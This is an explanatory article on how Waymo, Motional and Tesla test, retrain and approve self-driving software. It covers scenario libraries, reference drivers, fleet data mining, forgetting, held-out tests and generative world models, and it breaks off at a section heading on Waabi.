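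According to Kusano and colleagues, the software met the standard in San Francisco and central Phoenix. They also describe a release that caused more simulated collisions than its predecessor in one group of pedestrian conflicts. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked harder and earlier. The reference model's results changed too, because the car's new behaviour affected when the model began evasive action. The release still met the standard for that group, and Waymo accepted the change as more cautious. That may be right, but the example shows that the pass mark can shift when the software is retrained, even though the scenarios stay the same.

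### Sixteen fatal crashes

In a separate test, Waymo simulated reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in its operating domain in Chandler (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*). It replaced the driver who had to respond, first with its own software and then with NIEON, while the other party made the same dangerous move as in the real crash.

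The comparison covers 16 conflicts. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the crashes. NIEON prevented 10, reduced the severity of five, and had no effect on one. Overall, Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON.

Both did far better than the drivers in the real crashes, but 16 cases are too few to rank them. If two equally good drivers got different results in only two conflicts, there would be a 50% chance that the same driver did better in both. All the cases come from fatal crashes, so they don't test conflicts that human drivers usually get through without harm but software might not. The results are probably from old software, since Kusano and colleagues cited the study, with the same 84%, in 2022.

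### The Reference Driver

NIEON's response time depends on someone judging when a conflict becomes visible, which takes work and is partly subjective. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a successor called the Reference Driver, or ReD, which it says runs fully automatically and could be applied to thousands of scenarios. Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* repeats the company's comparison of ReD to a crash dummy that represents a person's behaviour instead of their body.

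*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) explains the research behind it, a joint project of Waymo and Delft University of Technology. The model continually predicts how the next few seconds could unfold. It rates futures higher if the car keeps its speed, stays in its lane, and avoids harsh braking, harsh steering and crashes. The further the current plan departs from such a future, the faster a measure of surprise builds up. When this measure reaches a threshold, the model drops the plan and searches for a better one.

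In one simulated run, the model driver follows another car at 54 km/h with a gap of 1.5 seconds. The car in front brakes hard. The driver needs 0.6 seconds to notice, because a small change in the apparent size of a distant car is hard to see. It takes another 0.6 seconds for enough surprise to accumulate, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake. In those 1.4 seconds, the driver's own car travels 21 metres.

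The researchers set the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict, one where a car ahead brakes and one where an oncoming car crosses into the lane. They then tested it on a third kind, where a car turns right into the driver's path without yielding. In a Canadian driving simulator, 26 people had faced each of two versions of this conflict for the first time. Without further tuning, the model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs.

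ReD also reproduces human failures. In a British simulator study, most people crashed when the oncoming car headed straight for them at a shallow angle, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. The model waited too long because its predictions left it unclear whether the other car would return to its lane, and because they assumed that drivers would follow the rules. When the researchers removed the random variation from these predictions, the model avoided all of these crashes.

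This makes ReD a better description of people than NIEON, but possibly an easier standard to meet in conflicts like this one. NIEON is given the best of three manoeuvres in hindsight, whereas ReD must choose under uncertainty, and software that crashed in four out of five such runs would match it. Waymo could make ReD stricter by changing its parameters, as it does for NIEON, and may use different settings for releases than in the research.

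The published tests also cover a much narrower range of situations than the library. They involve one other vehicle, which does not react to the driver. Schumann and colleagues write that the model needs further work to represent how people perceive a pedestrian stepping into the road, and that it does not account for fog or darkness. But 48% of the scenarios for San Francisco and central Phoenix involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

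### Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo uses the library to judge whether a new version of its software is good enough. It produces new versions through a learning process that it described in December 2025 in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. The process has three parts: the Driver, which controls the car; the Simulator, which produces traffic for the Driver to practise in; and the Critic, which evaluates the Driver's performance. Waymo develops all three from one large AI model trained on driving data. The full versions are too slow for the car and too expensive for large-scale simulation, so the company trains smaller models to imitate them.

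In what Waymo calls the inner loop, the Driver practises in the Simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. The outer loop starts on the road. Suppose a van pulls out of a driveway and a Waymo car brakes later than it should have:

1. The Critic finds the event in the log and flags it.
2. Waymo generates better responses to the same situation, such as braking a second earlier.
3. The Driver trains on these responses.
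4. The retrained Driver goes through tests in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the problem has gone.
5. The new version reaches the cars only after it has passed the company's release process.

The Critic also assembles sets of test situations automatically, so one flagged event can supply both training data and new tests. The training data and tests have to be separate, or the tests will measure only whether the correction worked. There is a similar risk with the collision-avoidance library, because engineers can also use it to test individual changes during development. After several years, a version may do well on the 13,000 scenarios partly because its developers kept the changes that improved the score.

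The Simulator has to let other road users react. If the old version let the van go first and the new one does not, a replay of the log would still show the van moving as it did before. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls such replays insufficient and closed-loop simulation critical. For situations that its cars have not recorded, Waymo generates artificial scenes with the Waymo World Model.

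The same post warns that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". A separate Critic reduces that risk, but it is not fully independent because it derives from the same model as the Driver. If that model had never learned to recognise a person lying in the road, the Driver might not brake, the Simulator might never generate the scene, and the Critic might not flag the mistake. Some mistakes would still show up without the Critic, for example through an impact or a passenger's complaint. Waymo's cars also carry a separate program that checks each path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic law, though this program also uses AI.

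### Twelve criteria for a release

Waymo first published its release methods, which already included collision avoidance testing, in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues turned these methods into twelve criteria. Several criteria combine different kinds of evidence, so the last column of the table gives only the main kind for each.

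| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse | Analysis |
| 2. Cybersecurity | Weaknesses that attackers could use | Analysis |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether each technical requirement has passed its check | Tests of requirements |
| 4. Collision avoidance | Conflicts started by others, compared with a reference driver | Scenario tests |
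| 5. Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles, compared with human drivers | Predicted road performance |
| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving | Predicted road performance |
| 7. Traffic rules | Passing scores by scenario group, and violations per mile | Scenario tests and predicted road performance |
| 8. Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users | Notable events found under all the criteria | Combined |
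| 9. High severity | Foreseeable situations that could cause grave injuries | Scenario coverage and predicted performance |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug | Road driving and simulation |
| 11. Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | Tracking of open problems |
| 12. Field safety | New dangers that appear in service | Observed road performance |

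The fifth criterion uses a predicted collision rate, which the collision-avoidance library does not provide. The prediction draws on real collisions and near misses from testing and earlier service, along with simulated ones, and can include crashes that the Waymo car would cause. Waymo compares the predicted number of collisions per million miles with a human benchmark.

The ninth is the closest to a check for what the library lacks. Reviewers consider how well the library covers foreseeable dangerous situations and how often Waymo still discovers new ones. A falling rate of discovery is a reason to believe that few remain, just as a shrinking number of types seen only once is in Good-Turing estimation. But the rate could also fall because the Critic has stopped finding those that remain. Favarò and colleagues call this part of the review qualitative and give no threshold.

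They also explain that a review of new software combines tests of the new version with road data from earlier versions that Waymo still considers relevant to how the new one behaves. Confidence in the prediction depends on how much the software has changed. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), an outside summary of Waymo's approach, says the acceptance criteria therefore count as predictions until deployment.

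### Who approves the software

Each method has an owner inside Waymo, who proposes targets and reports how the candidate software performed. A steering committee of senior managers and engineers reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, also internal, approves the targets before the evaluation and decides afterwards whether to release the software.

No formula determines the decision, and no criterion formally outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked entire deployments. The board can also approve a release with conditions, such as excluding dense fog, starting with a small part of the fleet, capping total mileage, or allowing fewer miles in a city where the software is less proven.

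A mileage cap limits the harm from a bad prediction but may not reveal that the prediction was wrong. At Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet should have about one every 1.5 million miles. If a new version were twice as dangerous and the cap were 500,000 miles, the fleet would still have a 51% chance of reaching the cap without an injury crash. Waymo's staff therefore have to watch for more frequent warning signs during the first weeks, such as close passes or sudden braking. Some problems have appeared only later and led to recalls.

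### The company as examiner

Waymo selects the scenarios, sets the pass mark and judges the result. This is a weakness even if everyone involved is honest, because many of the choices are matters of judgement, such as which conflicts belong in a group, how fast the reference driver reacts and which old road data still count. Each choice could make a release look a little better. Outsiders cannot easily check the effect, since Favarò and colleagues leave all targets out of their paper. They say industry and regulators will have to agree first on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks.

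Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says that no other developer of autonomous vehicles had published its safety process in such detail. Waymo's Safety Board fixes or reconfirms targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the result. The company also maintains a safety case, a documented argument that its release process works. Certified safety experts who did not develop or run that process wrote the safety case, and another independent reviewer checks it for bias. However, Favarò and colleagues describe this reviewer as internal, so the separation is between departments of one company.

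Some checks do come from outside Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined part of the company's mileage, as described at the beginning, and reached a similar figure for injury crashes. This tests what matters most, whether past predictions were accurate on the road, but the result arrives only after the software has driven millions of miles among the public. States also decide who may operate. According to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026), California issues permits in stages, Texas requires state authorization for driverless vehicles, and Pennsylvania relies on companies to certify themselves under detailed guidelines.

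The research on ReD has been peer-reviewed at *Nature Communications*, and Waymo offers its code for non-commercial research, so academics can run the human model on conflicts they choose and see where it crashes. To repeat Waymo's test of a release, they would also need the scenarios, the reference driver's settings and the candidate software.

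## Motional and Tesla: collecting situations from a fleet and retraining on them

Waymo's engineers devised and staged many of the conflicts in their library. A company can also search recordings of its cars' driving for situations that the software handled badly, which engineers call scenario mining, and retrain the software on what it finds. Motional, a robotaxi company backed by Hyundai, has described its method in some detail, and Tesla does something similar with its customers' cars. Retraining affects what the library's tests can prove.

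### How Motional finds its own mistakes

When Motional expanded to Santa Monica, on the Californian coast, its cars encountered many pedestrians carrying surfboards. Its recordings from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore had contained none. Motional's *Mining For Scenarios To Help Better Train Our AVs* (2022) uses this example to explain the purpose of the company's Continuous Learning Framework. A surfboard can hide half of the person carrying it, so software trained on ordinary pedestrians might recognise the person late or not at all.

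The car has a fraction of a second to interpret its sensor data. After the drive, Motional runs the same data through a slower offline system with far more computing power. Such a system can also use later parts of the recording, so once the surfer has turned and both legs are visible, it can trace the same person back to the moment when the cameras had captured little more than a board. Motional treats the offline labels as the truth and compares them with what the car's software reported at the time. The comparison can show that the car missed the surfer, misjudged the distance or predicted the wrong path.

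Each disagreement becomes an attribute in a searchable database. Hundreds of other attributes describe the car's speed and lane, and the type, speed and distance of each road user nearby. An engineer could search for all pedestrians within 20 metres whom the car failed to detect. To find the cut-in described at the beginning, the engineer would search for a slower vehicle that moves from the right-hand lane into the test car's lane, less than 20 metres ahead. TNO's StreetWise tags allow similar searches, but they describe only the traffic, while Motional's attributes also describe the software's errors.

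Engineers need correct labels to train on these scenes. If the car failed to detect a pedestrian, Motional sends the scene to human annotators. If the car only predicted the wrong path, the offline system can label the scene itself, because the recording shows where the pedestrian went. Once they have enough examples, engineers retrain the model, and they can penalise that error more heavily during training. They then test the new model on a set of pedestrian scenes and on the whole dataset, and deploy it to the cars if it has improved on both.

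The query can run again after every drive. Motional argues that this is more useful than simply driving more miles, because another ordinary saloon car in the training data hardly improves detection, while a single odd-looking racing trike may help a great deal.

But the comparison only finds cases where the two systems disagree. Suppose the car misses 2% of the surfers and the offline system misses 0.5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the comparison will find nearly all of the car's misses. If both learned from similar data, though, the car may also miss every surfer that the offline system misses, and the comparison would then fail to find a quarter of the car's misses. Motional also searches for swerves, taps on the brake and takeovers by the safety driver, none of which depend on the offline system.

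### What became of the framework

By 2025, Motional was replacing the search method because experts had to write the attributes and queries by hand, the rules became hard to maintain as they multiplied, and the database left out anything that nobody had defined as an attribute (Ho, 2025, *Omnitag, ML-Powered Multimodal Data Mining Framework*). Without an attribute for surfboards, for example, engineers could search for the errors that surfboards caused but not for surfboards themselves.

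With Omnitag, engineers search by example instead. A large model, pretrained on data from the web and adapted to Motional's recordings, turns video, sound and lidar data into lists of numbers, so that similar scenes get similar numbers. To find surfers, for example, an engineer supplies a few clips of them. The program then shows other clips, some similar and some not, and the engineer marks which ones contain surfers. A small model learns from these choices and tags the rest of the recordings. This makes it much easier to find more situations of a type somebody has already noticed, but it probably does less to reveal new types, since every search starts from an example.

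Motional also rebuilt its driving software. According to Tech Brew (2026), the company returned from a hiatus with a design somewhere between many specialised models and a single end-to-end network. Major (2025), who heads Motional, describes how the company trains the software in *Why an Exceptional Coach is Needed for Autonomous Vehicles*. The software first learns general driving from a very large dataset, with one part of the software training on tens of millions of scenarios. It then trains on a selection of rare situations, and it also trains in simulation.

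Major estimates that challenging situations take up less than 1% of driving time. If the training data contain too many of them, the car becomes overcautious and drives as if everyone were about to do something unusual. If they contain too few, it drives smoothly but without the caution it needs to prevent accidents. The best training mix is therefore unlikely to match real traffic, so engineers need a separate, unselected set of recordings to estimate exposure or missing mass.

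Motional has published more than 105 hours of unusual situations from five cities, including animals on the road and construction at night. Researchers can search them with Omnitag. CNA's *Hyundai-backed Motional launches driverless robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas* reports that on 2 December 2026 the company began its first commercial rides without safety drivers, using fewer than a dozen cars.

### What Tesla collects from its customers

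Motional uploads all the data from every trip, according to its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026). That is feasible for the few hundred cars it expects to have by the end of the year. Tesla has more than a million cars with its Full Self-Driving system, by Carscoops' count, so the cars have to select what to send.

In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described 221 triggers for collecting useful situations from the fleet. A trigger is a small program that detects one sign of such a situation, such as hard braking, an object that flickers in and out of detection, or a car cutting in. When it fires, the car saves a short clip for upload. Offline software, much like Motional's, labels each clip using what happened later in it, and Tesla trains on the labeled clips.

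Tesla also runs new software in the background while a person drives, which engineers call shadow mode. The software receives the camera images and computes what it would do, but has no control over the car. If a van pulls out and the driver brakes when the software would have kept the same speed, the disagreement can trigger an upload. The comparison is valid only for a moment, because once the car has slowed down, the software receives images of a situation that its own decision would not have led to.

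A simulator can continue from there. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, described a neural network simulator trained on the fleet's video. It generates what the cameras would show after each action the driving software takes, so Tesla can replay an old clip with a new version of the software and see where its decision leads. Such simulators raise their own questions about realism.

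### Eighteen billion miles

The figures below are the companies' own, except for Tesla's number of robotaxis, which comes from an independent tracking site.

| Fleet | Cars | Miles driven by the software | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, customers' cars | More than 1 million | 18.0 billion (November 2026) | The driver |
| Tesla, robotaxis | More than 1,300 | 10 million (December 2026) | Unclear how many miles had a supervisor |
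| Waymo | 4,000 | 271.3 million (June 2026) | No human driver |
| Motional | Fewer than a dozen on Uber's app | More than 2.6 million, before the launch | Safety driver |

Waymo's fleet size comes from The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*, and Motional's mileage comes from its own *Safety Drives Us*.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that safe unsupervised driving at scale may take roughly 10 billion miles of training data, according to *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (Teslarati, 2026). Electrek notes that his earlier figure was 6 billion. Tesla's customers have driven well past both figures and still have to supervise the system. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla used its October 2026 earnings call to promise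 unsupervised driving in customers' cars the following year.

The mathematics of missing situations does not set a fixed mileage requirement, whether 10 billion miles or any other total. A fleet that drives 10 billion miles should meet a situation that occurs once in a billion miles about ten times, so it will almost certainly have met it at least once. That does not guarantee that a trigger fired or that retraining solved the problem. Under Koopman's heavy-tail argument, there could also be any number of even rarer situations.

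### What outsiders can check

The mileage counter is Tesla's own. Each car reports its distance when the driver parks, according to the Hindi article *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग* in Amar Ujala. About 40% of the miles were in cities. The total combines miles driven on years of software versions, so it does not show how far cars have driven on the latest, version 15.

Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) gives Tesla's figures from that November, 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles, or one every 5.1 million miles. Tesla estimated that the average American driver has one every 0.7 million miles, about seven times as often. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, objects that the average American car is more than 12 years old and that many cars lack newer safety features.

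Tesla calls the comparison with manually driven Teslas the most valid one. In July 2026, Elluswamy said that Teslas using FSD travel twice as far between collisions as manually driven ones, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*, a post on a car-accessory company's blog. Changing the comparison group thus reduces the advantage from sevenfold to twofold, though the two figures may not count the same kinds of collision.

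Both figures describe the software together with a person who corrects it. Tesla later reported one major collision per 5.3 million miles on its safety page. If the software was at fault in all of these and drivers prevented nine out of ten such collisions, there would be one every 530,000 miles without drivers, which is worse than Tesla's own figure of one every 660,000 miles for the average driver. If drivers prevented only half, there would be one every 2.65 million miles, about four times the average driver's distance. The published totals aren't enough to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

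Tesla's *Article 39*, which supports its application to European regulators, also reports indirect measures, such as 74 to 84% fewer activations of automatic emergency braking than in manually driven Teslas. Like Nuro's search for hard braking, such measures can miss risks from automation. The document lists nearly 2 billion miles for 2025, whereas Teslarati reports 4.25 billion, so the studies presumably cover only some of the cars or software versions.

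Tesla's robotaxis should provide better evidence, but the record is short. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim Tesla made in July. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have an estimated 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.4 per 380,000 miles. A fleet with the same crash rate would have a 24% chance of driving that far without one. Tesla had earlier reported 14 crashes involving its Austin robotaxis to the US road safety authority, over roughly 800,000 miles. Electrek puts that at about four times the human rate, but the comparison may be too harsh because human drivers often don't report minor bumps.

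Even Tesla's robotaxi mileage is unclear. Amar Ujala gives about 6 million miles on 24 November. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, reports Tesla's claim of 10 million eight days later. If both figures counted the same kind of driving, some 1,300 cars would each have averaged about 385 miles a day between those dates, so the larger figure probably includes other driving. Readers can't tell from any of the totals which situations Tesla's library contains or lacks.

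### A large supervised fleet or a small driverless one

In November 2026, Tesla's customers drove about a billion miles in a little over three weeks. That is roughly 80 times the pace of Waymo's fleet, which drives 50 million miles a quarter. A situation that occurs once in 100 million miles should come up every two or three days in Tesla's fleet and twice a year in Waymo's. Even if Waymo's engineers recognised every case in their logs, Tesla's triggers would need to catch only one in 80 to find as many. The larger fleet therefore has a large advantage in collecting events between other road users, such as a lorry losing its load.

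The advantage is smaller for the software's own mistakes. An attentive driver often takes over before anyone can tell whether the software would have reacted in time, so the takeover may reflect a real failure or just a nervous driver. In a driverless car, the situation runs to its end and the log records what the software did.

Driverless cars also face situations that rarely occur when someone is at the wheel. A police officer may try to direct a car with no one in the driver's seat, or a stranded driverless car may block a fire engine. A supervised fleet can drive billions of miles without recording these situations, because the driver deals with them.

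Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. If many switch it off in snow or at difficult junctions, those situations will be rare in the supervised miles, even if they are common on the road. Tesla can partly make up for this by also recording manual driving, but it needs to keep manual and supervised miles separate when estimating exposure.

### When retraining undoes an earlier lesson

A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of numbers. Training it on surfers changes some of those numbers, which may also have helped it recognise cyclists in the rain, so it can get worse at recognising them. Researchers call this forgetting, and they usually guard against it by mixing old examples with the new ones.

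Lai, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Guided Never-Ending Learning to Drive*, a conference paper from 2024, measured forgetting in a network that learned ten cities one after another, starting with Karlsruhe and ending with Washington, from about 430,000 images. It had to predict the car's position at five moments over the next 2.5 seconds. After each city, it could keep only a small memory of old images to train on again. The researchers defined forgetting as

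F = average over earlier cities of (lowest error reached so far − error now)

If the error for Karlsruhe was once 0.50 metres and is 0.64 metres after the tenth city, Karlsruhe contributes −0.14. The table shows the results after the last city, for a small and a large memory. The researchers used the first three, older methods for comparison.

| Method | Average error, 3,000 images kept | Forgetting | Average error, 9,000 images kept | Forgetting |
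|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.76 m | −0.14 m | 0.77 m | −0.12 m |
| Rainbow Memory | 1.29 m | −0.43 m | 0.75 m | −0.18 m |
| PuriDivER | 0.85 m | −0.16 m | 0.72 m | −0.08 m |
| Lai and colleagues | 0.66 m | −0.07 m | 0.60 m | −0.03 m |

The method of Lai and colleagues forgot least, although its larger memory held only about 2% of the images. Five auxiliary models estimate the car's movement from the video, and the memory keeps the images on which they disagree most. Training also gives old images more weight over time, reaching 90% by the tenth city. In a second experiment, with 10 million images from YouTube, the method's final error was 1.13 metres, against 1.18 to 1.24 for the other methods.

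With a small memory, though, the network's error on the last city was about 0.3 metres higher than with unlimited memory and correct labels for every image. A company that has kept its recordings therefore has good reason to retrain on all of them, if it has the computing time.

These averages can also hide serious failures. Forgetting of −0.03 metres could mean that every prediction became 3 centimetres worse, which hardly matters, or that one in a hundred became 3 metres worse, which would put the car in the next lane. Testers have to look at individual situations to tell these cases apart.

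### Checking that old lessons still hold

A regression test repeats a situation that an earlier version of the software handled, to check that the new version still handles it. Motional requires every software update to pass large sets of these tests before it reaches public roads, and also replays hundreds of thousands of recorded miles with the new software. The need to catch such failures is another reason to test on the whole dataset, not just on pedestrians, after retraining for surfers.

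A regression set needs several examples of each type of situation. Suppose that after retraining, the software fails in 10% of all situations with a cyclist in the rain. If the set contains five such scenarios, the chance that the software fails in at least one is 41%, and with 30 it rises to 96%.

Motional also puts each major release through what it calls 15 years' worth of simulated driving. If that means driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, it comes to about 3.3 million miles. If it means 15 years of an ordinary American's driving, it is closer to 200,000. Neither would reach the 3.9 million injury-free miles that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires, even if simulated miles were as good as real ones. But the simulations can concentrate on difficult situations, so each mile provides more information about them.

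### Tests that the software has already seen

Suppose Motional has 200 clips of pedestrians with surfboards. If engineers train the software on all 200 and it then passes them all, it may have learned to recognise pedestrians with surfboards in general, or only the ones in those clips. The engineers could instead train on 150 clips and hold out 50 for testing. If the retrained software passes all 50, they can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 5.8% of similar situations.

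Developers have to split the clips into training and test sets by event, not at random. If the same surfer appears in six clips from one afternoon, all six belong in the same set. Otherwise, the software will be tested on a surfer from its training data.

A held-out set becomes a less reliable test if engineers keep using it to choose between versions. If 20 versions each fail in 6% of surfer situations, any one of them has a 4.5% chance of passing all 50 held-out clips by luck. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 60% if their results are independent, and the engineers would naturally pick that one. Successive versions resemble each other, so the real chance is lower than 60%, but still higher than 4.5%.

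Motional tests new software daily, promotes promising versions to release candidates, and then promotes the best-performing candidate. Because this candidate is chosen for its score, the score probably overstates its performance slightly. Motional puts the candidate through a separate validation campaign before driverless use, which corrects for this if the campaign includes scenarios that were not used to select it.

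A rare situation may have too few recordings to split between training and testing. If a company has three clips of a car towing a trailer on a long bar, holding one back for testing removes a third of its training material, but it can stage the situation to record more. A patent application, the European Patent Office's *Continuous Learning Machine Using Closed Course Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), describes a system that scores each situation from the road for importance and has the highest-scoring ones re-enacted on a closed course for training. The original clips would then be available for testing.

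### Old results and new software

A passing result applies only to the software version that was tested. Motional reviews its safety case when the software changes. Its engineers can reuse a recorded scenario, but they have to run it again on the new version.

The attributes in a mining database also go out of date. "Missed by the car's software" refers to the version that was driving that day. To find out what a new version would miss, engineers have to run it on the old sensor data, so they need to have kept the raw recordings. StreetWise's compact object lists are enough for counting cut-ins but not for this, because they contain only what some version of the perception software detected. Even the raw data lose some of their value if the company changes its cameras or lidar.

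The situations that are hard for the software change too. Ge, Wang and colleagues therefore propose a test set that keeps growing in *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (2024). They describe each scenario by quantities that govern how the surrounding vehicles behave, which makes it a point in a space of possible scenarios. A test counts as critical if the car comes too close to a collision or has to brake too hard. They also apply each result to similar scenarios within a small sphere around the tested point.

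After each round, the program uses the results to estimate where other critical scenarios lie and places new tests there. It then moves the spheres apart so that they overlap less and cover more untested space. Testing stops when the spheres fill a chosen share of the space. That share is meaningful only if the car behaves similarly throughout each sphere. After retraining, the old spheres are a useful place to start testing because they show where the previous version had trouble, but they don't prove how the new version will behave.

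Such a search finds failures that a fixed set would miss, but it gives each version different tests, a drawback that Kusano and colleagues at Waymo pointed out. Testers can avoid this by running both versions on both sets of tests.

### When the traffic changes

A scenario library slowly goes out of date as traffic changes, even if the software stays the same. Motional carried passengers in Las Vegas for Lyft from 2018 to 2023. When it began its own driverless service there in December 2026, Waymo had been offering public driverless rides in the city since September, and Amazon's Zoox had joined Uber's app in November. Recordings from the Lyft years can contain few, if any, encounters between driverless taxis. Two of these taxis might each wait for the other at a narrow spot, or pedestrians might step out more boldly once they have learned that such cars always stop.

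Motional uses road testing partly to judge whether unknown dangerous situations are rare enough, which is close to measuring the library's missing mass. These situations can become more common again when a company moves to a new city, as with the surfboards, or when traffic changes in a city where it already drives.

Engineers can look for such changes by repeating a mining query. Suppose it found 40 scooter riders crossing against a red light in 100,000 miles last year and 62 over the same distance this year. Chance would typically produce a difference of about ten, so the increase of 22 is probably real, provided the cars drove similar routes at similar times. The engineers should also run the same offline system on both years' recordings, because a version upgraded in between may find more riders only because it detects scooters better.

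## The Waymo World Model and Waabi World: generating situations no car has recorded

A mining query can only return what some car has already recorded. Motional could search its logs for surfers only after its cars had met a few. Companies therefore also generate situations by computer. Waymo does this with a model that was first trained on general video and then adapted to Waymo's sensors. Waabi, a Canadian developer of autonomous trucks, has tried to show that its trucks drive the same way in simulation as on the road. Others train programs to search for situations in which the self-driving car crashes, and under some conditions they can also use the results to calculate how often it would crash in real traffic.

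### From replaying a log to generating a scene

Suppose engineers want to test a new version of the software on the cut-in described at the beginning, in which a slower car moves in 18 metres ahead. Replaying the log fails as soon as the new version drives differently from the old one, because the log contains only the images recorded on the original drive.

Engineers can instead build a three-dimensional copy of the scene from the recording, for example with 3D Gaussian splatting, and compute new images from it. They can also edit the copy to move the other car to 9 metres. But the copy contains only the surfaces that the sensors captured. Waymo (2026), which announced its own alternative in February, says that the images break down when the simulated route differs too much from the original. That could happen if the new software changes to the left lane instead of braking, because the new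 images would have to show sides of vehicles that the cameras never recorded.

The alternative is a world model, an AI model that predicts how a scene will continue depending on what the car does, and generates the images as it goes. It fills in the unrecorded side of a vehicle with something plausible, based on its training data.

### How the Waymo World Model works

Waymo started from Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory that, like Waymo, is owned by Alphabet. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. A user describes a world in text and then moves through it while the model generates 24 images per second (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, *Genie 3*, 2025). The model bases each image on the earlier ones and the user's latest action, so errors tend to build up. In August 2025, the generated worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes.

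Waymo then trained the model further to produce both camera images and lidar data in the form its cars use. Ordinary videos contain no lidar measurements, so the model presumably learned from Waymo's recordings how images correspond to measured distances. It can apply this knowledge to objects no Waymo car has scanned.

Engineers can control the generated scene through driving actions, the scene's layout, or text. In the cut-in, the software's steering and braking would determine what the model generates next. Engineers could edit the layout to move the other car closer, change how it behaves, or add a lane. A line of text could turn day into night, cover the motorway in snow, or describe an entirely new scene. Waymo's demonstrations include an elephant, a tornado, a flooded street with furniture floating in it, and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex.

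The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with both camera and lidar data. Waymo considers this the most realistic use, since the scene really happened. The lidar data are still an estimate, because the dashcam didn't measure distances.

The Waymo World Model offers more than an edited log because it can generate viewpoints and objects that Waymo's logs lack. It can also simulate what would have happened if the car had driven on instead of yielding, but the result depends on how the model makes the other driver react. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list interactions between several independent road users or characters as an unsolved problem for Genie 3. Waymo's version may handle these interactions better because the company trained it further on driving, but its announcement includes no measurements of how realistically other drivers react.

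### Good images and correct reactions

The announcement contains no benchmark results and no evaluation by anyone outside the company, although benchmarks for such models exist. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, lists one made for driving, DrivingGen.

The chipmaker NVIDIA has published measurements for a comparable system. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes a model that generates 11 camera views and lidar data together. The paper compares the model's lidar output with real recordings over 99 sweeps (about ten seconds). A faster version needs only four computing steps for each piece of video, but its developers still have to work on preserving the slower version's lidar accuracy and detail. Waymo also uses a faster version of its own model for long scenes and says it remains highly realistic, but gives no figures.

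Convincing images don't guarantee that a world model reacts correctly, so measuring image quality would not be enough. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, Technical University of Munich, 2026) compared two driving world models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one that produced better video was worse at following the actions it was given. Two models are too few to establish a general rule.

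A conventional simulator calculates braking from equations that engineers can check against measurements. A world model learns from recordings how scenes usually continue, and most recorded drivers brake gently and stay in their lane. If the tested software swerves onto the hard shoulder at 110 km/h, the model has few similar examples, so its prediction is least reliable when the software does something unusual. Oefinger and colleagues therefore propose five levels of evidence. The last column shows how they apply to the cut-in.

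| Level | What developers have to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The video is coherent and steady | The cut-in looks like a real recording |
| 1 | Different actions lead to different results | The gap shrinks if the test car keeps its speed and grows if it brakes |
| 2 | Reactions are correct within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the simulator refuses other cases | The gap after braking is correct on dry motorways for ten seconds |
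| 3 | Engineers can trace a failure to the simulator or the driving software | They can tell whether the test car braked late or the other car jumped forward |
| 4 | Results in simulation predict results on the road | Software that does badly in generated cut-ins also does badly in real ones |

A result would count as evidence of safety only at level 4. Oefinger and colleagues tested the two models on levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2, and they say they don't yet know whether the levels are sufficient or in the right order. Waymo's public demonstrations illustrate levels 0 and 1 but include no measurements. The company may well have stronger unpublished evidence.

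### Waabi's paired runs

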